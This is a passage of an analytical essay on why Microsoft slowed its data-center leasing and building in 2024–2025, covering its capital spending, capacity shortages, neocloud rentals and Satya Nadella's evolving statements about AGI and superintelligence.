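But Meta and Oracle also bought Nvidia's chips and faced the same release schedule, yet they took over sites that Microsoft had given up. Spreading the work over two years also doesn't explain why SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of Microsoft's 2028 capacity by 2.5 to 3.5 GW. In the example, better chips let Microsoft build about 0.9 GW less, a quarter to a third of that cut. Unless the forecast refers to the very start of 2028, Microsoft gave up much of the capacity rather than just postponing it.

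### Too much in the wrong places

A large training center can be built almost anywhere with enough electricity, but the location matters more for a data center that serves customers. Nadella said Microsoft had needed to create an "EU Data Boundary" for European customers, so a site in Texas could not handle their requests even if they accepted slower answers. He wanted the freedom to build in Europe, India or the United Arab Emirates instead.

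Microsoft dropped foreign sites as well as remote American ones, whereas a company acting on this reason would have kept the foreign ones. Bloomberg reported that the projects Microsoft halted or delayed in early 2025 included sites in Indonesia, the UK and Australia, and SemiAnalysis's list of abandoned letters of intent includes India and the Nordic countries. TD Cowen even thought Microsoft was moving planned spending from abroad to the United States, and told clients that this suggested "a material slowdown in international leasing" (Vlastelica and Purnell).

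The foreign sites also suggest that the balance between training and serving isn't a full explanation, since a data center near London or Jakarta would presumably have served many local users. Perhaps these sites were the wrong size or in the wrong part of the country. TD Cowen's finding that Microsoft was still looking near its existing availability zones gives that some support. But data-residency law is the weakest of Nadella's reasons as an explanation for 2024, though it may better describe what he wanted to build next.

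### Too much altogether

In the March note, TD Cowen's analysts still believed, as they had at first, that Microsoft's cancelled and deferred leases pointed to "data center oversupply relative to its current demand forecast", as quoted by Bisnow. This is compatible with the OpenAI explanation, because Microsoft would have too much space on order if it had planned for OpenAI's growth and then declined to serve it.

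Microsoft was short of capacity in 2025, whereas a glut should have left it with idle capacity to sell. In January 2025, Hood expected supply to be roughly in line with near-term demand by the end of June. Three months later, Microsoft expected to be short of AI capacity beyond June, and in January 2026 it expected the shortage to last until at least June 2026.

This rules out a glut in 2025, but Microsoft could still have forecast one for 2027 or later. Hood reminded analysts in April that these decisions have lead times of two to seven years, depending on the stage of the project. A company that ordered too little space two years ago can be short of it today and still think it has ordered too much for two years from now.

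The best evidence for a gloomy forecast appeared a year later. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft CFO's AI Spending Runs Up Against Tech Bubble Fears* (2026) reports that Hood "stomped the brakes" in late 2024. Several people who worked with her said she questioned whether Microsoft's internal projections were reliable and thought the spending might become excessive. PYMNTS's *Companies Balance AI Opportunities With Fear of AI Bubble* adds, from the same reporting, that the company was surprised when demand then exceeded its supply.

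These sources are anonymous and were looking back after the decision had gone badly. Still, their account explains some things that Nadella's does not. General caution about spending would affect sites in every country, and Microsoft's own building projects as well as its leases. The timing also fits the slowdown in construction, which began around late 2024. But the leasing freeze began earlier, that summer, so Hood may have extended a slowdown that had already begun.

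Hood also gave cautious public guidance in January 2025, saying that capital spending would grow more slowly in the next fiscal year. In February, Nadella predicted that the industry's building would lower the price of computing, as The Decoder noted. A buyer who expects prices to fall has a good reason to delay some purchases.

### Slow construction, weak sales and "a lack of belief"

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues blame Microsoft itself for losing the Stargate contract. OpenAI went elsewhere because it wanted capacity as fast as possible. The first phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin site was not running more than two years after the company broke ground, while Oracle had computers working in Abilene 16 months after construction began there. The power lines for Microsoft's 1.5 GW expansion in Wisconsin would not be ready before mid-2027, about a year after the analysts expected Abilene to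 pass 1 GW.

Microsoft was slow to build by Oracle's standards but not by its own. It told Wisconsin Public Radio in March 2025 that the first data center at its Wisconsin site was "fully on track" to open in 2026, and the data center opened in June of that year. Nadella said that in Atlanta, where QTS put up the building, Microsoft took about 90 days to go from receiving the space to running a real workload. Slow construction is a good explanation of why OpenAI looked for other suppliers. It does not explain why Microsoft dropped leases, since landlords construct leased buildings. Nor does it explain why Microsoft stopped work on the second phase in Wisconsin, because stopping could only slow the expansion.

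SemiAnalysis also pointed to weak sales. Demand for Microsoft's own AI products and demand from businesses were both below expectations, according to *Microsoft downshifts on data centers*, The Decoder's summary of the firm's April report. The report's subtitle mentions weak adoption of Copilot, the AI assistant that Microsoft sells with its Office programs.

Microsoft's figures from January 2025 look much better. Its AI revenue was running at more than $13 billion a year, up 175% and ahead of its own expectations, and the number of people using Copilot daily had more than doubled in a quarter. But Nadella did not give the number of users, and a small number can double easily. Microsoft's search for data-center space is more useful evidence. A company with a disappointing Copilot would be expected to cut the capacity for serving it, which is needed mostly near the businesses that pay for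 it, but TD Cowen found Microsoft still looking for space in those markets.

Two other theories also fail to explain the slowdown. Data Center Frontier suggested that Microsoft might be moving from leased space to its own data centers, but Microsoft froze its own projects too. Another theory was that Microsoft was waiting for power, but Patel and colleagues found that the stalled projects had already secured power.

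The harshest charge comes from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who say Microsoft handed sites to its competitors out of "tepidness and a lack of belief in AI". A company that did not believe in AI would presumably have cut its most ambitious projects first, and Microsoft kept building the Fairwater sites. But it had planned those sites in 2023 and 2024, and finishing a half-built data center takes less confidence in AI than starting one. Stronger evidence against the charge is that Microsoft later resumed the second phase in Wisconsin and, according to Lockwood's *Mount Pleasant*, has won approval for 15 more data-center buildings there.

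The same SemiAnalysis report describes the loss of OpenAI's business as partly "a conscious decision", made to protect the quality of Azure's revenue. If so, disbelief in AGI explains little of the loss. The milder charge that Microsoft underestimated demand for computing power from companies such as Meta is more convincing. That forecasting error is consistent with the story about Hood.

### Which explanations depend on AGI

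The most likely explanation is that Microsoft chose to limit its dependence on OpenAI, and that Hood's distrust of the forecasts then made the slowdown broader and deeper. New chips affected the design and timing of some sites. Slow construction in Wisconsin helped push OpenAI toward Oracle.

Few of these explanations require Microsoft to have had a view about when AGI will arrive. Data-residency law and the danger of relying on one customer would be the same whether AGI were three years away or thirty. Hood's caution depended on a view about demand over the next few years, but she could have reached that view because she thought large companies adopt new software slowly. Only the claim that Microsoft slowed down because it doubted AGI is directly about how far AI will go, and it has the least evidence.

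However, Microsoft's reasons for slowing down depend on AGI not being certain to arrive soon. In the chip example, a year's delay costs $18 billion in rent. Anyone sure that AI would do most cognitive work by 2028 would put the cost of that delay far higher and worry much less about whether OpenAI could pay its bills.

One of Nadella's interviewers, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, asked him what a hyperscaler should do if it thought that what Sam Altman expected in three years would arrive in 2040 instead. Nadella did not give a date. He said that computing for research should grow on a fixed schedule, perhaps tenfold every two years or less, and that a company should treat the cost as research spending. Everything else should follow demand, though a company could build somewhat ahead of its customers as long as its plan did not go "completely off kilter". This rule makes sense for a company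 that does not know when AGI will come, but not for one that is sure it will come soon.

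## What Microsoft spent afterwards, and whether it had built too little

Microsoft's capital spending rose throughout the slowdown. Its quarterly reports add up to about $88 billion for fiscal 2025, when the cancelled leases made the news, and about $145 billion for fiscal 2026. It spent $45.2 billion from July to September 2026, 30% more than a year earlier. The company had forecast more than $50 billion for that quarter, according to Bishop (2026), *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*.

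### How spending rose during a leasing freeze

Microsoft spent most of the increase on chips. Each quarter Hood tells investors roughly what share of spending went to short-lived assets, mainly processors, and what share went to long-lived ones such as buildings and finance leases. The dollar amounts below are those shares multiplied by the totals.

| Quarter | Capital spending | Short-lived share | Short-lived assets | Long-lived assets |
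|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $34.9 billion | About half | $17 billion | $17 billion |
| October–December 2025 | $37.5 billion | About two thirds | $25 billion | $13 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $31.9 billion | About two thirds | $21 billion | $11 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $41.0 billion | About two thirds | $27 billion | $14 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $45.2 billion | About three quarters | $34 billion | $11 billion |

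Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets doubled in a year, while its spending on long-lived ones fell by about a third. An accounting change in July 2026 explains some of the most recent drop, but most of the decline came earlier. Many of the new chips must have gone into buildings that Microsoft had leased or started before mid-2024.

Leases also appear late in the accounts. Hood reminded analysts on Microsoft's April 2026 call that a finance lease is counted in full only when it begins, which can be two years after signing. Converge Digest reports $11.1 billion of new leases for July to September 2025, most of which Microsoft had probably signed before the freeze. The totals for the next three quarters were $6.7 billion, $4.7 billion and $5.6 billion. The effect of a mid-2024 freeze should have begun to show at about that time, though Hood attributed the quarterly swings to normal timing.

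Record spending in 2025 is poor evidence against the reports of a slowdown, because much of it resulted from decisions Microsoft made in 2023. Hood said in April that higher component prices would add about $25 billion to the year's spending, so some of the increase bought no extra computing power.

### From $190 billion to $170 billion

In the same April call, Hood forecast capital spending of roughly $190 billion for calendar 2026. By October the forecast was about $170 billion, but three quarters of the difference came from accounting rather than lower planned spending.

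The cause is an accounting change Microsoft adopted in July, which lengthened the assumed useful life of its buildings from 15 years to 25. Under US accounting rules, a lease that covers most of a building's useful life counts as a finance lease, and companies commonly set the threshold at 75%. The change raised Microsoft's threshold from a little over 11 years to nearly 19. A typical 15-year lease therefore became an operating lease, which isn't included in reported capital spending, even though the rent stayed the same. Hood restated the forecast as about $175 billion and said the investment plan had not changed.

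The other $5 billion came from a real delay. Some of the chip capacity Microsoft had arranged to rent from other companies slipped into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), a Chinese account of the October call. Late deliveries also help explain why the September quarter fell short of its forecast.

All three forecasts are for the calendar year, so they should be compared with the roughly $118 billion Microsoft spent in calendar 2025, not the $145 billion for fiscal 2026. Microsoft spent about the same amount in the first nine months of 2026, which leaves about $52 billion for the last quarter, consistent with Hood's forecast of more than $50 billion.

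### The shortage

Microsoft has repeatedly misjudged when its shortage of capacity would end. Hood had forecast that supply and demand would balance by June 2025, but the company was still short of capacity in October 2025, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, even though it planned to raise its AI capacity by more than 80% that fiscal year. In April 2026 Hood expected to remain constrained "at least through 2026". *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) quotes her in October: "We still have demand that exceeds supply."

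Hood had an incentive to tell investors this, as any cloud company would, but there is better evidence than her word. In the spring of 2026, engineers got chips running ahead of schedule, and Azure sold the extra capacity within the quarter. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's executives told Business Insider computing power was so short that the company gave it to Copilot before Azure's customers.

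Rationing of this kind had already upset investors in January 2026. Azure had grown 39% in the previous quarter, slightly more than Microsoft had forecast, but the shares fell in after-hours trading. On the call (Microsoft (2026)), Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley said investors had expected slower growth in capital spending and faster growth in Azure. Hood answered that Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the graphics chips that came online in the previous two quarters, but some had gone to Copilot and to Microsoft's own researchers.

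Investors do not seem to have been asking Microsoft to build more. The shares rose 9% in July, when Hood left the underlying spending plan unchanged, and SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026) attributed the rise partly to relief about spending.

Azure's growth has since accelerated to 40%, then 43%, and then 48% in the latest quarter. Faster growth is consistent with a capacity shortage, because customers were waiting for the capacity Microsoft added. It added about a gigawatt in the last quarter of 2025 and another in the second quarter of 2026.

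The 1.5 GW of self-build projects that SemiAnalysis counted as frozen could have brought Azure nearly $16 billion a year, or about 12% of its current revenue, at the rent of $10.4 billion per gigawatt used earlier for the chip example. The gross profit would be about $5.5 billion at the margin Patel gave for Oracle, or about $10 billion at the 65% that Microsoft's cloud business earns. Even the higher figure is only about 5% of Microsoft's gross profit in fiscal 2025. These estimates assume that Microsoft could have got the chips, so they are closer to an upper limit than a best guess.

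Nadella also turned some customers away. In June 2026 he told Ben Thompson that Microsoft was not renting graphics chips alone, without its software and services, to "Neolabs", the newer AI laboratories (Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*). He called such sales "easy money" for anyone who wanted short-term Azure revenue, but he preferred to keep the capacity for long-standing business customers, Microsoft's own applications and its research.

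Thompson asked whether Microsoft had underinvested, and Nadella said, "Not really." But he also said he wished he could take on more of the new laboratories but "we just cannot", which is hard to reconcile with having built enough. He may have meant that Microsoft had built enough for the business he wanted most.

### Renting from neoclouds

Microsoft covered part of the gap by renting from neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nebius announced a contract with Microsoft worth $17.4 billion in September 2025. In November, IREN announced a five-year contract worth $9.7 billion, and Lambda announced one it described only as multibillion-dollar. Microsoft also rents from CoreWeave and Nscale.

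Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues call this the "worst option", because Microsoft pays the neocloud's profit margin on top of the cost of the chips. If Nebius and IREN earn the 35% margin that Patel gave for Oracle, Microsoft could have kept about $9.5 billion of the $27 billion in those two contracts if it had built its own data centers in time. In return, the neoclouds rather than Microsoft will own the ageing chips and the buildings when the contracts end, and will have to find the next tenant.

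The rented capacity has also arrived late. ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) reports that Business Insider used satellite images to trace the delays Hood mentioned in October to construction by neoclouds, including Nebius and IREN. IREN has moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026).

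In November 2026 Microsoft began cutting back on these suppliers. Blanco (2026), in *Microsoft recorta neoclouds*, relays a CNBC report that Microsoft wants to work with a few key providers while it builds more of its own capacity. Microsoft declined an option to more than double its rental from Nscale in Texas, which could have brought Nscale tens of billions of dollars (ServerNews, *Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale*, 2026).

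Microsoft had also let a rental of AI cloud capacity from Oracle lapse and spent recent months switching it off, as Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026) reports. The capacity had served conversational search on Bing, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Microsoft Is Winding Down Oracle AI Cloud Use* (2026). It ran on older Nvidia chips that no longer met Microsoft's specifications.

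This came within days of Hood's latest statement that demand exceeded supply. Even with that shortage, Microsoft evidently wants only recent chips in suitable places, and it will give up others that another company may be happy to rent.

### Nadella's forecast of a glut

In February 2025 Nadella predicted that this kind of shortage would turn into a surplus. In the interview *Satya Nadella*, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a company expecting AI to transform the economy should be spending $800 billion, not $80 billion. Nadella replied that supply and demand had to match at some point. He said that companies and governments would race to build, that "there will be overbuild", and that prices would come down. He was "thrilled" that he would be leasing a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028.

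Nadella was right about the race to build. By Herrera's count, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta expect to spend more than $700 billion in total on capital projects in 2026. But he was wrong about prices, at least up to late 2026, because demand has grown faster than supply.

Oracle said in September 2026 that it was renewing four-year-old contracts for graphics chips at 20% above the original price, according to now財經's *AI丨微軟據報逐步終止租用甲骨文AI雲端算力*. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, a four-year-old chip should rent for about a quarter of its original price. Oracle's customers are paying nearly five times that. Oracle is only one seller, it has a reason to publicize good news, and its figure excludes customers who didn't renew, such as Microsoft. Still, Hood pointed to prices in the spot market, where customers rent chips at short notice, as a sign of the same shortage.

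Data-center space is also scarce. JLL found that customers had already committed to 92% of the North American pipeline, so landlords probably have little reason to lower their rents.

Nadella could still get his cheap leases, since the years he named have not begun. Any such leases may come from the neoclouds, whose shares lost almost half their value in a month, according to Blanco. クラウド Watch's *需要は強いのに売られるネオクラウド 80％超が独立維持は困難との予測も* (2026) reports that demand for their chips is strong but that they rely on borrowing to expand, and cites a forecast that more than 80% of them will struggle to stay independent. A neocloud that cannot pay its lenders may have to rent out its chips cheaply despite strong demand, and Microsoft, which still has cash left after its capital spending, would be well placed to rent them.

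Nadella still worries about a glut. On the July 2026 call, he said everyone was reading about 1873, the year a boom in American railway building ended in a financial panic.

### The profit that went to Oracle

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate how much gross profit Microsoft missed by being cautious. By their estimate, Oracle signed contracts with OpenAI worth more than $420 billion in twelve months, which would yield about $150 billion in gross profit, or $30 billion a year over five years. They say that an extra $30 billion would have raised Microsoft's fiscal 2025 gross profit of $194 billion by more than 18%.

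The correct figure is about 15%. (Subtracting the $30 billion from the $194 billion before dividing gives 18%, which may be how the mistake arose.)

A larger problem is that Microsoft would have had to expand well beyond its plans from before the slowdown to earn the $150 billion. At $10.4 billion per gigawatt per year, contracts worth $420 billion over five years need about 8 GW, not far short of the 9.5 GW that SemiAnalysis expects Microsoft to have in total in 2028. Microsoft paused about 3.5 GW. If OpenAI had rented all of that on Oracle's terms, Microsoft's gross profit would have been about $65 billion over five years.

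The usual reply is that OpenAI might not pay. In a rough calculation, Oracle's costs on these contracts would be about $270 billion. A supplier that commits to all of that spending at the start gains $150 billion if OpenAI pays in full, and loses about $100 billion if OpenAI stops paying after two years and nobody else wants the chips. Under these assumptions, the contracts are worth taking unless the chance of default is close to 60% or higher.

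That ignores the cost of tying up the money. If the supplier needs to earn 10% a year on its capital, a default risk of about 28% is enough to make the contracts a bad bet. Reasonable people in 2024 could have estimated OpenAI's risk as higher or lower than that.

If OpenAI defaulted, a supplier could easily rent the chips to someone else in the market of 2026. But OpenAI would be most likely to default if demand for AI fell short of expectations, and other customers would probably be scarce then too.

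Microsoft's own exposure to OpenAI weakens the credit-risk argument. In January 2026 OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog, or roughly $280 billion, which is two thirds of the sum Oracle had signed for. Credit risk can explain why Microsoft did not want another $420 billion from OpenAI, but this does not show that Microsoft considered OpenAI a bad credit risk. Microsoft has meanwhile found other customers. Nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in fiscal 2026 came from outside the leading AI laboratories, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing by May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity.

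### Why a shortage does not prove a mistake

Microsoft ended up with less capacity than it could have sold. Whether it made a mistake depends on what it could have known in 2024, and a careful company should expect to run short fairly often.

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. At a business with a gross margin of 35%, a unit of capacity that sells earns $35 for every $100 of revenue, and one that sits idle loses the $65 it cost. Adding another unit is profitable on average only if the chance of selling it is above 65%. A company that stops building at that point will be short of capacity about two times in three, even if its forecasts are sound. At the 65% margin of Microsoft's cloud business, it would be short about one time in three.

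Two years of shortage are not strong evidence against the rule, because both came from the same surge in demand and so are closer to one unlucky outcome than several. However, the calculation leaves out customers who go elsewhere and never return, which is a reason to build more than the rule implies.

The rule gives much less support to Microsoft's freeze on its own building projects. An idle building without chips costs a little over $0.9 billion a year per gigawatt, by the estimate given earlier, while a full one earns about $3.6 billion in gross profit even at Oracle's margin. At those figures, a company should keep putting up buildings until the chance of having too few is only about 20%, then wait to see demand before it orders the chips. Hood described much the same approach in July 2026. Holding back on chips alone in late 2024 would have been easy to defend, but Microsoft also held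 back on buildings, which were cheaper and took longer to replace. The best defense of that decision is that the next generation of chips might not have fitted the buildings.

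## What Nadella said about AGI, from February 2025 to November 2026

Nadella's rule that most AI spending should follow demand dates from a February 2025 podcast interview, where it was one step in an argument about AGI. In *Satya Nadella — Microsoft's AGI plan & quantum breakthrough*, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Microsoft's AI revenue of $13 billion a year might grow tenfold in about four years. He asked what the company would do with so much machine intelligence and whether it would need AGIs to earn $130 billion.

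Nadella answered by talking about the economy rather than Microsoft. If intelligence was about to become abundant, he said, "the first thing we have to observe is GDP growth". He put growth in the developed world at about 2%, or roughly zero after inflation. Published rates of about 2% normally allow for inflation already, so his figure of zero was too low. He said people who compared AI to the Industrial Revolution should be able to point to growth on that scale. The rate he gave varied, from 10% to 7%, then 5% for the developed world after inflation, and finally 10% for the whole world. An economy doubles in about 14 years at 5% and in about seven at 10%. He expected most of the gains to go to the companies that use AI, and thought the technology industry would do well enough as a result.

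Nadella then said, "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me." Benchmark hacking means tuning a system to score well on a test without making it better at what the test is meant to measure. A company that chooses the test, runs it and announces the result has proved little to anyone else. Whether or not growth is a good measure, no AI company can set the world's growth rate. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"* contrasted the remark with the ambitions of labs like OpenAI, but Nadella's "us" included Microsoft.

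He then said technology companies could "go off the rails" by getting excited about what they were building and forgetting to ask who would use it. He checked for this by looking at Microsoft's revenue from inference, which means running models for customers. He said supply and demand didn't have to match at every moment, but a company needed proof that its past investment had created current demand. It could then invest again, "maybe exponentially even".

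### The $800 billion objection

Patel saw a contradiction. The world economy is worth about $100 trillion, so 10% growth would add $10 trillion a year. A company that thought this could happen within a couple of years, with computing power as the main bottleneck, should be spending $800 billion, not $80 billion.

Nadella agreed but objected that "build it and they'll come" was a supplier's way of thinking. He said Microsoft had already taken some of that risk and that customers had to appear at some point. Patel countered that Microsoft had backed OpenAI in 2019, before there was a product to sell, and that the railway builders of the Industrial Revolution had not waited for ticket revenue. "There was a lot of money lost," Nadella said. Patel conceded this but thought that even some chance of growth five or ten times faster would justify spending hundreds of billions. Nadella replied that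 Microsoft needed computing that could serve the next big model as well as train it, or it could not profit from its investment.

Patel's objection is a good one, but it holds only if the growth comes soon. Chips bought in 2025 will be five or six years old by 2031, and a company that expected 10% growth in 2035 would gain little from owning them. Nadella named no year, so he could sincerely hope for 10% growth and still refuse to spend as if it were two years away. It was also unclear where the money would come from, since $800 billion was nearly seven times the cash Microsoft's operations had generated the year before.

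Nadella's and Patel's views were closer than their figures suggest. If Microsoft's AI revenue had kept growing by 175% a year and capital spending had grown at the same rate, spending would have risen from $80 billion to $800 billion in a little over two years. Nadella's rule therefore allows Patel's figure once there is enough demand. The rule's weakness is that data centers take time to build, so a company that insists on proof of demand will run short of capacity when demand jumps, as Microsoft did.

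### What he claimed and what he did not

Patel's own show notes promised to explain why Nadella "doesn't believe in AGI". Windows Central presented his complaint about definitions as part of his "beliefs on AGI", in an article about his dismissal of milestones. Coverage like this runs together four claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- AGI has no good definition.
- A company's own declaration of AGI is worthless.
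- AI will not put an end to human cognitive work.
- AGI is far off.

In February 2025 Nadella made all of these claims except that AGI is far off. He gave his views on definitions and on work at the end of the interview, when Patel asked him whether AGI "is a thing". Patel used AGI to mean a system that automates all cognitive labor, or anything that anybody can do on a computer.

Nadella objected to such definitions because cognitive labor keeps changing. He granted that AI could probably automate today's knowledge work, and said he would be glad to let it sort his email. But he would then have something else to do, such as reviewing the three drafts the AI flagged as most important. "Don't conflate knowledge worker with knowledge work," he said. Patel asked whether AI would ever be able to review the drafts too. Nadella answered that it might, but that by then "there will be a third thing".

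Nadella had conceded a great deal, because many people would call a system AGI if it could do all of today's knowledge work. Patel's definition also covers the third thing, provided that people do it on a computer. Nadella's argument works only if people learn new tasks faster than AI does or have customers who prefer a person, and he offered neither reason. He correctly said that earlier tools had changed cognitive work without abolishing it, but none of those tools could learn the new work.

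Patel argued that people could end up like horses, which are still better than cars on some terrain, though nobody employs millions of them. Nadella replied that this was "one very narrow dimension", since people had valued what we now call cognitive labor for only about 200 years. He asked whether AI and quantum computers discovering new materials would take away everything else humans can do. He saw no reason why powerful machines and human "cognitive agency" could not coexist.

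Nadella's answer was about human abilities, so it does not really address Patel's question about employment. A horse can pull a cart as well today as it could in 1900, but horses lost their work because something cheaper came along.

He had given a better answer earlier in the conversation. He said that some of today's best-paid work might become a commodity, while people might come to value other kinds more, such as helping a patient with physical therapy. He added that a democracy could not remain stable if capital earned a return and labor earned none, and that this would be "another rate limiter" on AI. That limit depends on what voters will tolerate, and it would apply however capable the machines became.

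Most of his other reasons for caution were similar. He thought the law might be the biggest obstacle, because somebody has to be liable for what an AI does, and no society would let a person escape blame by saying "AI did that". He thought a runaway AI might one day be a real problem, but expected legal problems to come sooner. When Patel pointed out that some country might have more permissive laws, Nadella said the world knew how to deal with rogue states.

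He also expected companies to change slowly. Before spreadsheets and email, a multinational put together its forecast from faxes and office memos, and it had to reorganize the whole process to benefit from the new tools. All of this would delay the effects of AI, but it doesn't indicate how soon anyone could build AGI.

Patel reminded Nadella of a line in his 2017 book about "birthing a new species" whose intelligence might have no upper limit, and asked whether superhuman intelligence would arrive while Nadella was chief executive. Nadella talked about trust and the legal system and gave no date.

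### "No one is close"

In October 2025, after Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their contract, Nadella came closer to saying that AGI was some way off. The hosts of TBPN, a live technology talk show, asked him about the moment when OpenAI would declare AGI. Nadella said the first step was "broad intelligence", and that the industry had yet to get rid of "jagged" performance, where systems are excellent at some tasks and unreliable at others. He said nobody could claim to have general intelligence until people could trust a system at "two nines, three nines, four nines".

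The nines refer to reliability of 99%, 99.9% and 99.99%, and the differences between them are large on long jobs. If an AI agent has to complete 100 steps and any mistake ruins the result, it will succeed about 37% of the time at 99% reliability per step and 99% of the time at 99.99%. So a model can do very well in a short test and still be useless for a week's work. According to TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025), Nadella also said that he and Sam Altman agreed that the term AGI had become nonsensical.

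Sharma's *Satya Nadella and Sam Altman Jointly Address Key Issues* reproduces the investor Brad Gerstner's interview with both men the day after Microsoft's earnings call. Gerstner said Nadella had stated on the call that nobody was close to AGI and that it would not come soon. Altman said Gerstner was trying to stir up a conflict between him and Nadella. Nadella did not dispute Gerstner's account, and he agreed with Altman that they needed a formal process for judging AGI.

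This is the best evidence for the claim that headline writers had attributed to him eight months earlier. But it is secondhand, and "not soon" is weaker than "far off", especially when the speaker will not say how long he has in mind.

### November 2025

Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Nadella again in November 2025, this time with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. Dylan Patel said that many people in the field thought AI would be the last technological revolution, and that Nadella seemed to see it differently. Nadella said AI might be the biggest thing since the Industrial Revolution, but that these were "early innings" and further progress would take some real scientific breakthroughs as well as a lot of engineering. He was optimistic that scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers add computing power and data, would continue to hold.

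He also said he viewed AI as a tool. He liked the computer scientist Raj Reddy's metaphor that AI should be either a "guardian angel" or a "cognitive amplifier". Like many earlier tools, AI did things only humans had done before, and some people found it more mysterious than a tool for that reason.

Nadella had high hopes for AI as a tool. He said the Industrial Revolution took about 70 years to show up as economic growth because people first had to change how they worked. With AI, he said, what had taken 70 or even 150 years might take 20 or 25, and with luck the world might compress 200 years of industrial change into 20.

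If output per person grew by an average of 1% a year over those 200 years, it rose about sevenfold. To repeat that in 20 years, as he hoped, it would have to grow by about 10.5% a year, which is very close to his test of the previous February. His 20 to 25 years are the nearest he came to giving a date for AGI. Counted from the release of ChatGPT, they would end between 2042 and 2047. But they describe how long AI might take to transform the economy, and AGI could exist for many of those years before it showed up in the growth figures.

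Nadella was also planning for AI that worked without supervision. He described one future in which people use Copilot and direct its agents, and another in which a company gives an AI agent a computer and lets it work "fully autonomously". Microsoft would then earn much of its money by supplying those agents with computers, storage, identities and security. He expected Microsoft to charge per agent as well as per user.

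Nadella sounded most disbelieving when Dwarkesh Patel described a model that could learn on the job as people do. Copies of it would work throughout the economy and, unlike people, could pool everything they learned. Patel asked whether the company that owned it would be impossible to catch. Nadella said that if a single model saw all the data and never stopped learning, "that's game set match", but he did not expect this to happen. He said programmers already used several models, just as companies use several kinds of database, and he doubted that one model could win in every country and every line of business at once.

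Nadella was denying that a single model would win, not that AGI was coming. His answer would still be right if four companies each built an AGI able to do most cognitive work. Later in the interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that Nadella expected AI to take a while but thought Altman would be right "eventually". Nadella did not correct him and went straight on to how a company should plan its spending.

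### Microsoft's superintelligence team

In the same interview Nadella promised a "world-class superintelligence team", which Microsoft announced that week. Mustafa Suleyman runs Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models, and he set out the team's aims in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He described AGI as the point at which an AI can match people at all tasks, and superintelligence as going far beyond that. Axios reported in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) that Karén Simonyan, the division's chief scientist, and other senior researchers would move to the new work.

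Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) reports that Microsoft had earlier agreed, as part of its partnership with OpenAI, not to pursue AGI. Nadella therefore had little reason to promote AGI as a goal for Microsoft when he spoke to Patel in February.

Suleyman rejected a "race to AGI" and said that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) nevertheless described the company as entering a race. His "humanist" superintelligence would consist mostly of systems for particular fields, with limits on their autonomy. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) notes that Microsoft was willing to give up some capability to keep control.

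Suleyman's main example was medicine. A Microsoft system had solved 85% of a set of difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20% at best, and he expected "medical superintelligence" within a few years. By this definition, Microsoft could have a superintelligence without having AGI, because a system that diagnoses better than any doctor may be unable to do anything else. The 85% result also somewhat resembles the evidence Nadella had dismissed in February, because Microsoft tested its own system on a test it had chosen. Suleyman called the result a sign of progress and did not announce a milestone.

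The team is good evidence that Microsoft took very advanced AI seriously, but not that it expected to have it soon. Nadella said superintelligence still needed five to eight more breakthroughs, and that the team should be ready for them. The effort was also small. Microsoft had trained its own text model on about 15,000 H100 chips, while each Fairwater was to have hundreds of thousands of newer ones. Nadella did not want to use more computing power on repeating OpenAI's work, because Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's models for another seven years.

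### "AGI-pilled"

In June 2026 Nadella told Stratechery that he had first thought of models as simple services that software calls, and then as something like databases, but now thought "they're really more than that". Seven months earlier he had compared models to databases to explain why no single model would win.

He now worried about companies whose suppliers' models learned everything the companies knew. He said that a firm would need "token capital" alongside its human capital, meaning its own models that improve with its private data and tests. (A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes.) He said that a world with only two firms would need only two leading models, but he expected at least as many firms as there are today.

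In an essay that month, Nadella extended the argument to politics. *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* (Battelle, 2026) quotes his warning that if a few models took all the value, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it". Battelle also noted that Nadella's remedy suited Microsoft well, since the company had released its own models for businesses the week before. Later in June, *Microsoft CEO warns AI's future can't be monopolized* (Okemwa, 2026) reported a similar warning about a few powerful firms "eating up the economy".

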